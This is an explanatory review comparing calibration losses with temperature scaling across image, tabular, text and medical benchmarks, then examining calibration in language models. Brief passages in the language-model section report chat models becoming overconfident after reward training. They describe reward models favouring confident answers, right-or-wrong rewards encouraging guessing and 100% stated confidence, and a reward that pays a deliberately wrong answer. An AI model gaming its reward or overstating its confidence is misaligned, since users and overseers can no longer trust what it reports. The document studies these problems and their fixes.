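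The large gain on CIFAR-100 is hard to attribute to the slower last layer, because the ordinary networks used a learning rate of 0.0001 in every layer, a tenth of the rate for most of the COG network. Kalampalikis and colleagues also cut COG's learning rates tenfold every 10 epochs, a schedule they don't mention for the ordinary networks. The COG networks therefore hardly changed after the first few dozen of their 300 epochs, and stopping training early can reduce overconfidence by itself. The ordinary network's accuracy of 65.0% was also low, since Berta and colleagues reached 73% on the same data with a network of only 18 layers.

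Temperature scaling may also have done worse than it should have, lowering ECE on CIFAR-100 only from 26.6% to 18.9%. Kalampalikis and colleagues fitted the temperature with the original 2017 program, and Berta and colleagues had found that existing programs sometimes stop at a poor value. The replacement by Berta and colleagues uses a simple search that reliably finds the best temperature.

A smaller test with a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 is easier to interpret, because most of the COG network used the same learning rate (0.0001) as the ordinary baselines. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 75.0%, and NLL fell from 0.81 to 0.76, which is also the NLL that temperature scaling reached.

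The gains in accuracy didn't carry over to corrupted images. On corrupted CIFAR-10, the ResNet trained with COG had an accuracy of 68.8%, compared with 74.3% for the one trained the ordinary way. On corrupted CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 44.1%, compared with 45.9%, even though it had been far more accurate than the ordinary one on clean images.

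## How much accuracy do calibration losses cost in practice, and what do they add to temperature scaling?

Most results come from papers that introduced a loss and tested it against a few others. These papers used different training schedules, tuning and rules for choosing the final network, so a fall in accuracy in one can't be compared with a rise in another. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, from October 2026, trained cross-entropy, six established calibration losses and its own method, NeSCal, under the same protocol.

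### Eleven tasks under one protocol

The comparison has eleven tasks:

- **Images:** a 50-layer ResNet and a wide ResNet on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a 50-layer ResNet on Tiny-ImageNet.
- **Tables:** a small fully connected network on Helena (100 classes), Jannis (4 classes) and Covertype (7 classes).
- **Text:** a convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups, and small classifiers on top of a frozen RoBERTa for Amazon reviews with two and with five classes.

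The established losses are focal loss, label smoothing, MbLS and the penalties MMCE, MDCA and soft AvUC. Within a task, every loss used the same network, optimiser and data. The settings for each loss, and in most tasks the epoch to keep, were those with the lowest validation NLL. Most results are averages of four runs.

Choosing the epoch by NLL probably removed much of the overconfidence that calibration losses are meant to reduce. With cross-entropy, the 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 had an ECE of 5.9% and an accuracy of 75.3%. Mukhoti and colleagues had measured 17.5% and 76.7% for the same design after 350 epochs. Training here lasted only 200 epochs, which may explain part of the difference. Whatever the cause, the calibration losses had less overconfidence to correct than in the older comparisons.

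### Changes in accuracy

The table shows how accuracy changed relative to cross-entropy, in percentage points.

| Loss | Average, five image tasks | Average, three tabular tasks | 20 Newsgroups | Tasks with lower accuracy | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal loss | +0.29 | −0.76 | +2.59 | 6 of 11 | 1.92 |
| Label smoothing | +0.40 | +0.26 | +6.30 | 1 of 11 | 0.11 |
| MbLS | +0.36 | +0.16 | +5.73 | 1 of 11 | 0.35 |
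| MMCE | −0.59 | +0.07 | +3.19 | 5 of 11 | 0.90 |
| MDCA | −0.09 | +0.06 | −0.48 | 7 of 11 | 0.62 |
| Soft AvUC | −0.01 | +0.05 | +0.77 | 5 of 11 | 0.52 |
| NeSCal | +0.76 | +0.29 | +0.26 | 2 of 11 | 0.17 |

The six established losses lowered accuracy in 25 of 66 comparisons, but by more than one point in only two. Both were focal loss, on Tiny-ImageNet (1.9 points) and Covertype (1.2 points), and both drops were clearly larger than the variation between runs. Many of the other differences were not clearly larger than that variation. On the CIFAR tasks, for example, the accuracy of cross-entropy alone had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.8 points.

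MMCE is the other loss that consistently lowered accuracy on images, with drops of 0.25 to 0.9 points on all five tasks. On the Amazon reviews, no loss changed accuracy by more than 0.12 points, perhaps because training updated only a small classifier on fixed features.

The gains of about six points on 20 Newsgroups are unusually large. Mukhoti and colleagues had earlier found that label smoothing gained only 0.7 points on the same articles. The later network kept its word representations fixed and was trained on about 13,600 articles, so it may have overfitted in a way that label smoothing prevented.

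These losses of accuracy are small partly because the paper chose the penalty weights by NLL. A weight that lowers accuracy a lot usually raises NLL too, so this method tends to exclude it. By contrast, Yoon and colleagues used a rule for ESD that allowed small losses of accuracy in exchange for a lower ECE.

### ECE before and after temperature scaling

The paper then fitted a temperature for every trained network on the validation data. Each cell below gives ECE before and after that correction.

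| Loss | CIFAR-10, ResNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet | Tiny-ImageNet | Covertype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.5% → 0.6% | 5.9% → 1.6% | 5.8% → 2.0% | 1.1% → 1.3% |
| Focal loss | 1.1% → 0.9% | 2.7% → 2.1% | 3.1% → 2.3% | 14.3% → 2.9% |
| Label smoothing | 4.0% → 1.4% | 1.4% → 2.5% | 4.6% → 2.5% | 3.2% → 1.2% |
| MbLS | 2.1% → 1.5% | 3.8% → 1.9% | 2.7% → 1.5% | 0.5% → 0.6% |
| MMCE | 0.8% → 0.8% | 6.0% → 1.8% | 4.6% → 1.8% | 1.1% → 1.1% |
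| MDCA | 2.6% → 0.7% | 6.1% → 1.7% | 6.0% → 1.6% | 1.2% → 1.0% |
| Soft AvUC | 2.6% → 0.7% | 5.8% → 1.9% | 6.3% → 1.4% | 1.4% → 1.1% |
| NeSCal | 2.3% → 0.6% | 4.0% → 1.6% | 2.0% → 1.7% | 1.2% → 1.0% |

Temperature scaling reduced the gap in ECE between the best and worst loss functions from 2.2 to 6.3 percentage points, depending on the CIFAR task, to between 0.5 and 1.1 points. After scaling, cross-entropy had the lowest or second-lowest ECE in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, the wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, its ECE was 1.9%, compared with 1.5% for NeSCal.

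On Tiny-ImageNet, the calibration losses did better against temperature-scaled cross-entropy. Five of the seven had a lower ECE, but by no more than 0.6 points. On a test set of 10,000 images, differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise.

MDCA and soft AvUC barely changed ECE on the CIFAR tasks, even before temperature scaling. Selection by NLL may have favoured weak penalties, and the comparison paired MDCA with cross-entropy, although MDCA had performed better with focal loss in the paper that introduced it.

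Temperature scaling raised ECE in a few cases, such as label smoothing on CIFAR-100. It uses the temperature that minimises validation NLL, which may not be the one that minimises ECE.

On Covertype and Jannis, cross-entropy was already well calibrated, with an ECE of 1.1% and 1.5%. Focal loss raised it to over 14% on both, presumably because it lowers confidence and there was hardly any overconfidence to correct. Temperature scaling reduced these figures to 2.9% and 5.6%, still well above those for scaled cross-entropy. The search for γ included 2, 3 and adaptive versions, but not a constant γ of 1, a milder setting that might have raised ECE less.

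### Does lower confidence in training make later correction harder?

Calibration losses might also interfere with temperature scaling. A network trained to be less confident could start with better probabilities but gain less from temperature scaling, and end up with worse probabilities than a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy. NLL is the right measure for this comparison because, once a temperature has removed the error in confidence common to a network's predictions, most of the remaining differences in NLL come from refinement.

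The table gives NLL for the wide ResNets. The last two columns show on how many of the nine tasks other than the Amazon reviews each loss had a lower NLL than cross-entropy.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | CIFAR-100, before | CIFAR-100, after | Tasks better than cross-entropy, before | Tasks better, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.197 | 0.158 | 0.879 | 0.807 | – | – |
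| Focal loss | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.768 | 0.768 | 5 | 5 |
| Label smoothing | 0.184 | 0.183 | 0.839 | 0.837 | 4 | 2 |
| MbLS | 0.179 | 0.171 | 0.821 | 0.817 | 7 | 3 |
| MMCE | 0.179 | 0.178 | 0.884 | 0.831 | 5 | 4 |
| MDCA | 0.195 | 0.168 | 0.879 | 0.814 | 4 | 3 |
| Soft AvUC | 0.209 | 0.164 | 0.869 | 0.821 | 5 | 6 |
| NeSCal | 0.175 | 0.157 | 0.776 | 0.761 | 9 | 9 |

Label smoothing and MbLS support the concern that a calibration loss can do better than cross-entropy before temperature scaling but worse after it. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing had an NLL 7% lower than that of cross-entropy before scaling and 16% higher afterward, because scaling reduced the NLL of cross-entropy by 20% and that of label smoothing by only 0.3%.

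Focal loss also lowers confidence, but its NLL stayed below that of scaled cross-entropy on all four CIFAR tasks. The difference was small on three of them (such as 0.845 against 0.849 for the 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100) and clear only for the wide ResNet on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet and the three tabular datasets, focal loss had a higher NLL than cross-entropy both before and after scaling (0.293 against 0.248 after scaling on Covertype, for example). So lowering confidence during training doesn't by itself make temperature scaling less effective, and the way a loss lowers confidence seems to matter.

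With label smoothing, the confidence of the wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 still separated right answers from wrong ones. Ranking the predictions by confidence, keeping only those above a cutoff, and averaging the error rate over every possible cutoff gives 5.3% for label smoothing and 6.1% for cross-entropy. In contrast, Xia and colleagues found that label smoothing makes confidence a worse guide to errors on ImageNet.

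Besides this ranking, NLL depends on how much probability the network gives the true class when its top prediction is wrong. Müller and colleagues found that label smoothing trains the network to treat all wrong classes alike. This could worsen NLL on those misclassified examples. The results are consistent with this explanation, but no experiment in the paper isolates the effect.

A single temperature may also be too simple a correction for these networks. The paper tried four other corrections, including LoCal, which learns new logits from the network's internal features and the labels of similar examples. On CIFAR-10, LoCal lowered the NLL of the wide ResNet trained with label smoothing from 0.183 to 0.164. Training with cross-entropy and using one temperature still did better, at 0.158, even though the paper chose LoCal for this network using the test results.

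### NeSCal: agreement between neighbours

NeSCal was the only loss with a lower NLL than cross-entropy on all eleven tasks, both before and after scaling. It adds a penalty on disagreement between similar training examples:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × average JS(pᵢ, pⱼ)

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q) / 2

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions that share no class. Training goes as follows:

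1. The network trains on cross-entropy alone for part of the run, which on CIFAR means 50 to 125 of the 200 epochs.
2. The program computes the internal features of every training example and links each one to its ten nearest neighbours. These links stay fixed.
3. Training continues with the penalty, which compares each prediction with the most recent predictions for its neighbours.
4. The weight λ falls gradually to zero by the end of the run.

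Smoothing can do harm when neighbours differ in difficulty. Let a be the true chance that a prediction is right and e its confidence minus a. If two neighbours have the same predicted class, replacing both confidences with their average lowers the total squared error only when

(aᵢ − aⱼ)² < E[(eᵢ − eⱼ)²]

where E averages over training runs. Suppose the true chances are 0.9 and 0.6 and the confidences are 0.95 and 0.70. The left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.0025. Averaging gives both predictions a confidence of 0.825 and raises the total squared error from 0.0125 to 0.056. Smoothing therefore needs neighbours that are about equally hard but have different errors.

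The choice of neighbours mattered in practice. For the 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, NLL before temperature scaling was 0.803 with real neighbours, 0.879 with randomly linked examples at the same penalty strength, and 0.878 with plain cross-entropy.

On artificial data, NeSCal beat temperature scaling when the network was overconfident in some regions and underconfident in others, even with the temperature chosen on the test data. When the network's confidence was off in the same direction everywhere, temperature scaling did best and NeSCal did worse than plain cross-entropy.

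NeSCal's gains are mostly on images. Before temperature scaling, it lowered NLL by 4 to 12% on the image tasks and by 0.4 to 1.3% on tables and text. After scaling, its NLL for the 50-layer ResNets on the two CIFAR datasets was about 6% below that of the best other loss. For the wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, its NLL was practically the same as that of scaled cross-entropy. Training on CIFAR took less than 1% longer with NeSCal.

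NeSCal improved calibration but reduced accuracy when some training labels were wrong. The paper replaced 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels at random and kept the settings tuned on clean labels. ECE for the 50-layer ResNet improved from 16.0% to 9.7%, but accuracy fell from 61.0% to 57.0% and NLL worsened from 1.71 to 1.92.

### Medical vision-language models

A vision-language model classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) tested calibration losses on such models using retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. They kept each network fixed and trained only a few vectors that stand in for words in the descriptions, using 16 images per class. They tested twelve combinations of network and image type, with three runs each.

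The table averages their results over the twelve combinations. The last column is for images from other sources than the training images.

| Method | Change in accuracy | ECE, same source | ECE, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | – | 6.7% | 19.5% |
| MDCA | −0.5 | 6.7% | 18.1% |
| Label smoothing | −0.1 | 8.4% | 17.1% |
| MbLS | 0.0 | 6.8% | 19.3% |
| Logit-range penalty | −5.5 | 19.8% | 19.8% |
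| Temperature scaling | +0.1 | 8.1% | 19.8% |
| MCM | −0.1 | 5.9% | 18.6% |

The large accuracy losses in this benchmark come from one method, a penalty meant to keep the logits within the range they had before tuning. On the APTOS retina photographs, it lowered the accuracy of a CLIP vision transformer from 77.9% to 56.8% and also worsened calibration, raising ECE from 4.0% to 24.9%. The benchmark lists identical results for some pairs of different networks under this penalty, so the penalty's average is rough. The accuracy of MDCA, label smoothing and MbLS stayed within one percentage point of cross-entropy's in every combination except one, where MDCA lost 2.4 points.

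None of these three losses improved calibration much on images from the same source, probably because most of the networks were underconfident to begin with. Sharifdeen and colleagues therefore designed MCM to widen the gaps between the true logit and the others:

loss = cross-entropy − α × average gap + β × variance of the gaps

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, MCM had a lower ECE than cross-entropy in ten of the twelve combinations, although the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The two exceptions were on the tissue slides, where overconfidence was more prominent. ECE rose from 7.0% to 9.9% for one network and from 6.2% to 8.6% for the other.

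MCM can also trade calibration for accuracy. For the CLIP transformer on retina photographs, increasing α from 0.1 to 0.3 raised average accuracy from 69.1% to 70.5% and ECE from 3.4% to 6.8%.

Temperature scaling raised average ECE from 6.7% to 8.1%. Much of the increase came from EyePACS, a set of retina photographs, where ECE was between 1.4% and 3.3% with cross-entropy but usually above 7% after scaling. A temperature fitted on representative data should rarely make calibration this much worse, so the fitting may have been faulty. EyePACS is also an odd test of calibration. Up to 74% of its photographs show healthy eyes, and nearly all the tuned networks had an accuracy of about 74%. A program that always answered "healthy" with a confidence of 0.74 would be about as accurate and have an ECE near zero.

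### When nobody can fit a temperature

Temperature scaling needs labelled data that the network hasn't trained on, and *Socrates Loss* argues that this makes it unsuitable for some uses. Data may be too scarce to set any aside. People also download pretrained networks and train them further on new tasks, and a temperature fitted on the old task doesn't change the weights they start from.

The first argument is weakened by the fact that calibration losses need held-out labels too. Researchers have to choose γ, α or λ, and in the comparisons above they did so on validation data. The second argument would be stronger with evidence that well-calibrated pretrained networks stay better calibrated after further training, but the paper notes that this question is unexplored. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, label smoothing made features less useful for a new task, so building calibration into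 the weights can also do harm.

The paper's own loss adds an extra class, "unknown", to the network's outputs. For one example, with p the probability of the true class and u that of the unknown class,

loss = −(1 − p)^γ · [t · log p + β · (1 − t) · log u]

The first factor is the focal weight. The target t starts at 1 and follows the network's predictions. After each epoch it becomes αt + (1 − α)p, where α is a setting between 0 and 1. On an example that stays difficult, t falls and the unknown class counts for more.

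The factor β is the highest probability among the wrong classes minus u, the probability of the unknown class, or zero if that difference is negative. If the network assigns 0.3 to the strongest wrong class and 0.1 to the unknown class, β is 0.2, and training raises u. Once u reaches 0.3, this term is zero. The network can therefore assign probability to the unknown class instead of to a wrong answer.

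The paper reports a better balance between accuracy and calibration than existing methods on four datasets. It divides those methods into single losses, which train steadily and calibrate well but classify less accurately, and two-phase methods, which classify better but are unstable and worse calibrated. The eleven-task comparison only partly supports this description, because label smoothing and MbLS are single losses and each matched or beat the accuracy of cross-entropy on ten tasks.

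### Corrupted images and new hospitals

A temperature fitted on ordinary data can be wrong when the inputs change, and a calibration loss might then be worth more. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* tested its image networks on pictures with added noise, blur and similar damage. These are averages over the five image tasks, without temperature scaling:

| Loss | Accuracy, corrupted images | ECE, corrupted images |
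|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 53.1% | 20.5% |
| Focal loss | 52.9% | 12.5% |
| Label smoothing | 53.0% | 15.5% |
| MbLS | 53.2% | 16.9% |
| MMCE | 52.4% | 16.8% |
| MDCA | 52.6% | 20.7% |
| Soft AvUC | 53.1% | 20.5% |
| NeSCal | 54.2% | 17.4% |

Focal loss lowered ECE by eight points with almost no loss of accuracy. But the baseline was a cross-entropy model without temperature scaling, and a temperature above 1 would have lowered that model's ECE as well. In the AvUC experiment on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, training with AvUC lowered ECE by more than twice as much as a temperature fitted beforehand. The experiment used only one small network, but it suggests that training can help where a fixed temperature is not enough.

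The advantage may come from lower confidence on every image, rather than from recognising unfamiliar ones. If focal loss taught networks to recognise unfamiliar images, they should also be better at telling house numbers from familiar images. For the 50-layer ResNet, the chance that a house number got a lower confidence than a familiar image fell from 94% to 90% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 75% to 81% on CIFAR-100. Mukhoti and colleagues had found a much larger gain for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, but that result doesn't seem to generalise.

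In the medical benchmark, testing on images from a new source roughly tripled the ECE of cross-entropy, and no method kept ECE below 17% on average. Sharifdeen and colleagues also ranked the methods by calibration on images from the training source and on images from other sources, then compared the two rankings with a correlation that is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. The correlation averaged −0.06 over 30 tests, none of which showed a significant positive relationship. With a version of ECE that uses equal-sized bins, some of the rankings for retina photographs did hold on other sources.

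The differences between methods in the last column of the medical table are hard to trust. Temperature scaling cannot change accuracy, but in one combination it averaged 47.7% accuracy on new sources, compared with 40.1% for cross-entropy. The two figures must come from different networks or different test conditions. If chance or set-up can move accuracy by over seven points, a difference of one or two points in ECE is weak evidence of the loss's effect.

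### Seeds, tuning and the selection rule

NeSCal's inventors ran the eleven-task comparison and tuned their own method most thoroughly. On CIFAR, they searched 30 or 35 combinations of penalty weight and starting epoch for NeSCal, up to 25 combinations for MbLS, at most six weights each for MMCE and MDCA, four versions of focal loss, and two values for label smoothing. A wider search finds better settings on average, so part of NeSCal's lead may come from tuning.

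The tuning used two of the four random seeds in the final averages. This is a minor problem because the test images were separate, but it makes the final runs less independent. The paper relies on consistency across tasks instead of testing each difference. After scaling, NeSCal had a lower NLL than cross-entropy on all eight image and tabular tasks, which would be unlikely by chance if the tasks were independent (p = 0.008). They aren't fully independent, because four of them share two datasets.

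In the medical benchmark, the standard deviation of ECE over three runs with different seeds was 0.25 points for the steadiest retina network and 2.5 points for one of the least steady. With the less steady network, a single run could easily reverse the order of two losses.

The metric used to select a model can matter as much as the loss used to train it. In *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, choosing NeSCal's settings and epochs by validation ECE instead of NLL improved test ECE by 0.85 points on average but worsened NLL by 0.017. For the 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 4.0% to 2.5%, while NLL rose from 0.803 to 0.871, which erased most of NeSCal's NLL advantage over cross-entropy (0.878).

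Even with the settings fixed, the choice of epoch can change the result. *Socrates Loss* reports that the calibration of existing methods fluctuated from epoch to epoch, in ways that depended on the dataset and the network. It therefore recommends plotting accuracy against calibration error throughout training, not just comparing the final networks.

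## Do the same causes and remedies apply to language models?

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Its last layer is a softmax over the vocabulary, so every prediction is a classification, and pretraining minimises the same cross-entropy loss used to train image classifiers. Pretrained models are nevertheless often well calibrated. Chat models become overconfident mostly during later training, which often maximises a reward instead of minimising cross-entropy.

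### Token probabilities and stated confidence

On a multiple-choice question, the model's confidence can be measured as the probability it assigns to the token for its chosen letter, which is a softmax output like an image classifier's confidence. A user can also ask the model to write down how likely its answer is to be right. This stated confidence is generated text and need not match the token probabilities.

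The probabilities a language model writes in its answers can differ a lot from its token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's written probabilities were much better calibrated, even after temperature scaling.

### Why pretraining gives fairly good calibration

The best-known early evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plotted token probabilities against accuracy on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but later training made its calibration significantly worse. Accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions hardly changed, going from 73.7% before the later training to 74.0% after.

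Pretrained language models are probably well calibrated partly because they are trained on most of their text only once or a few times, so they cannot memorise most of it. The vision transformer that received new images in every epoch had similarly little opportunity to memorise its training data.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) adds a second reason. Błasiok and colleagues had shown that a miscalibrated classifier could lower its loss by adjusting its confidence, and the paper extends this result to language models. If such an adjustment is easy to learn, a model should already have learned it during pretraining, though this is again an assumption.

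For free-text answers, the model must also be able to tell from the question alone how likely it is to end up with each answer. "Paris" and "It's Paris" give the same answer but start with different tokens, so to make that answer less likely, the model has to adjust its probabilities from the first token on, before it has written any of the answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in over 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and larger or more accurate models were no better calibrated than others.

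When the pretrained models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they became underconfident. The most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the samples gave it. If 30 of 50 samples agree, the confidence is 60%, even if such answers are right nearly every time. This fits the theory, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it.

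A well-calibrated language model can still make false statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a calibrated pretrained model must make errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

### Instruction tuning and training on preferences

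After pretraining, developers usually train the model on example answers to instructions, still with cross-entropy. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that get a high reward. This reward does not require the language model's probabilities to match its accuracy.

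*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six pretrained models with their finished chat versions on MMLU. The table shows accuracy and the ECE of the token probabilities, with the chat versions used in their normal chat format.

| Model | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, chat | ECE, pretrained | ECE, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
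| Llama 3.1, 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3, 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3% | 24.5% |

On average, accuracy rose by 4.8 points and ECE by 15.8. The later training accounts for 13.1 points of the rise in ECE, and the chat format for the other 2.7. The Brier score also worsened for all six models, despite the higher accuracy.

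These measures probably cover only the chosen answer, although the paper describes them as covering all four options. The smaller Gemma chat model has a Brier score of 0.42 and 58% accuracy, which would be impossible if the score covered all four options. If it covers only the chosen answer, the model was almost as overconfident as it could be, since its ECE was about the same as its error rate.

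Stated confidence was also more poorly calibrated in the chat models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in each of the four options separately, as a percentage. Average ECE was 39% for the pretrained models and 61% for the chat models. This test is hard because three of the four options are wrong, so a model that always stated 100% would have an ECE of 75%.

Part of the excess confidence depended on who appeared to have given the answer. When the prompt attributed the same answer to the user instead of the model, the chat models' stated percentages fell by 18 points on average, and so did their ECE. Like temperature scaling, this correction needs no retraining and leaves the answers unchanged.

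It is less clear which stage of training harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The pretrained version and one trained on example answers were both better calibrated than a third, which had also been trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers using direct preference optimisation. But *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that training on example answers significantly harmed calibration, and that RLHF then added little further harm. That model had gone through its examples three times, so it may have become overconfident by memorising them, as image classifiers do.

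Training on preferences can cause overconfidence if the reward favours confident answers. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models tended to give higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, whether or not they were right. It tested two corrections, one to how the reward model is trained and one to how the reward is calculated. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, a Llama model trained with ordinary RLHF had an ECE of 17.3% and an accuracy of 76.4%. The corrections lowered ECE to 12.1% and 4.6%, with accuracy at about 77% for both.

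Ordinary RLHF did not raise ECE in that test. Before RLHF, the model had an ECE of 20.8% and an accuracy of 71.8%, so the gain in accuracy was enough to narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing

Developers train models to reason about mathematics and similar subjects with a simpler reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p, while "I don't know" earns 0, so a guess is never worse and usually better. The reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a model loses no reward by always stating 100%. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks score answers the same way, which gives developers a reason to keep rewarding guesses. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore argues that benchmarks should measure calibration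 alongside accuracy.

### A Brier score in the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a close counterpart of a calibration penalty. The model writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score of the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out to

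p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p, its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues proved both properties.

The table shows the expected rewards when the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right.

| Response | Right-or-wrong reward | Brier term only | Both together |
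|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess, confidence 100% | 0.30 | −0.70 | −0.40 |
| Best guess, confidence 30% | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| Deliberately wrong answer, confidence 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the Brier term alone, a deliberately wrong answer earns the most, because the model can be certain that it is wrong. This is equivalent to the classifier that reaches zero calibration error by ignoring its input. Weighting the Brier term too heavily has the same effect. With twice the weight, the best guess would earn at most 0.30 − 0.42 = −0.12, less than the deliberately wrong answer.

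A proper loss with no upper limit also fails. If the reward used log loss instead of the Brier score, a deliberately wrong answer would earn more than any answer less than about 65% likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues took a pretrained Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and trained it further on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the information it needed. In a separate experiment, they trained on mathematics. They also tried a correction after training, in which a second language model learned to predict whether the first one's answers were right.

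| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Six other tasks: accuracy | Six other tasks: ECE | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.7% | 53% | 53.3% | 40% | 56.1% | 39% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37% | 53.9% | 46% | 72.9% | 26% |
| Right-or-wrong reward, then second model | 63.0% | 7% | 53.9% | 24% | 72.9% | 10% |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 3% | 56.2% | 21% | 72.7% | 10% |

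The "six other tasks" columns show results for models trained on HotpotQA. Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the Brier score lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 37% to 3% and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. On mathematics, it lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

On HotpotQA, the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward had an ECE equal to its error rate, which suggests it stated nearly 100% confidence almost every time. Its ECE was still lower than the pretrained model's, because it was right more often. Training on this reward raised ECE only on the other tasks, where accuracy barely improved.

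Most of the improvement on HotpotQA came from matching the overall level of confidence to accuracy. A model that always stated 62% would have a Brier score of about 0.24 there, and the model trained with the new reward scored 0.21. Its confidence also helped somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 69% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

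The model trained with the new reward was also prompted to reason about uncertainty before stating a confidence. Without this reasoning at test time, its ECE rose only from 3% to 9%. Adding the same prompt to the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward lowered its ECE only from 37% to 34%, so the reward mattered far more than the prompt. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence the model states during its reasoning.

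### Distillation from a teacher that has seen the answer

In on-policy distillation, the model writes an answer and a teacher supplies target probabilities for each token. The teacher can be the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a correct solution. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied how this training affects the model's stated confidence.

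If the text includes a confidence, the student learns to copy that too. If the student gets a question right in three of eight attempts, its confidence should be about 38%, but a teacher with the solution in its prompt can justifiably state a confidence near 100%. Zhang and colleagues proved that the student can't in general work out the teacher's chance of success from the question alone, and that its best estimate, measured by squared error, is its own success rate.

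Their remedy, CaOPD, changes only the confidence target:

1. The student answers each training question several times, usually eight.
2. A program checks the answers and calculates the share that is right.
3. This share replaces the confidence in the student's text and in the teacher's prompt.
4. Distillation continues as before.

They tested it on chemistry questions and on choosing the right software tool for a request, using two existing distillation methods. SDFT shows the teacher a solution from the dataset, and SDPO shows the teacher feedback or a successful attempt by the student.

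| Model and task | Distillation | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, CaOPD | ECE, ordinary | ECE, CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, chemistry | SDFT | 49.1% | 50.0% | 48.6% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, chemistry | SDPO | 80.6% | 80.3% | 15.7% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, tools | SDFT | 67.6% | 70.6% | 32.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, tools | SDPO | 66.2% | 70.9% | 29.8% | 13.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B, chemistry | SDFT | 45.2% | 44.8% | 42.9% | 17.6% |
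| Olmo 3 7B, chemistry | SDPO | 63.0% | 64.0% | 28.6% | 24.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B, tools | SDFT | 67.6% | 72.1% | 30.4% | 17.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B, tools | SDPO | 68.0% | 67.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% |

CaOPD lowered ECE in all eight comparisons and never reduced accuracy by more than 0.4 points. Its accuracy gains on the tool task are less certain. The SDFT accuracies on that task are all multiples of 1/68, which suggests a test set of only 68 requests, so a three-point gain would mean two more correct requests.

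Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. After SDFT, average confidence stayed near 100% at every size, while with CaOPD it rose with accuracy. They call the first pattern a "Scaling Law of Miscalibration", but the gap between confidence and accuracy narrows as models grow, because accuracy rises while confidence stays constant.

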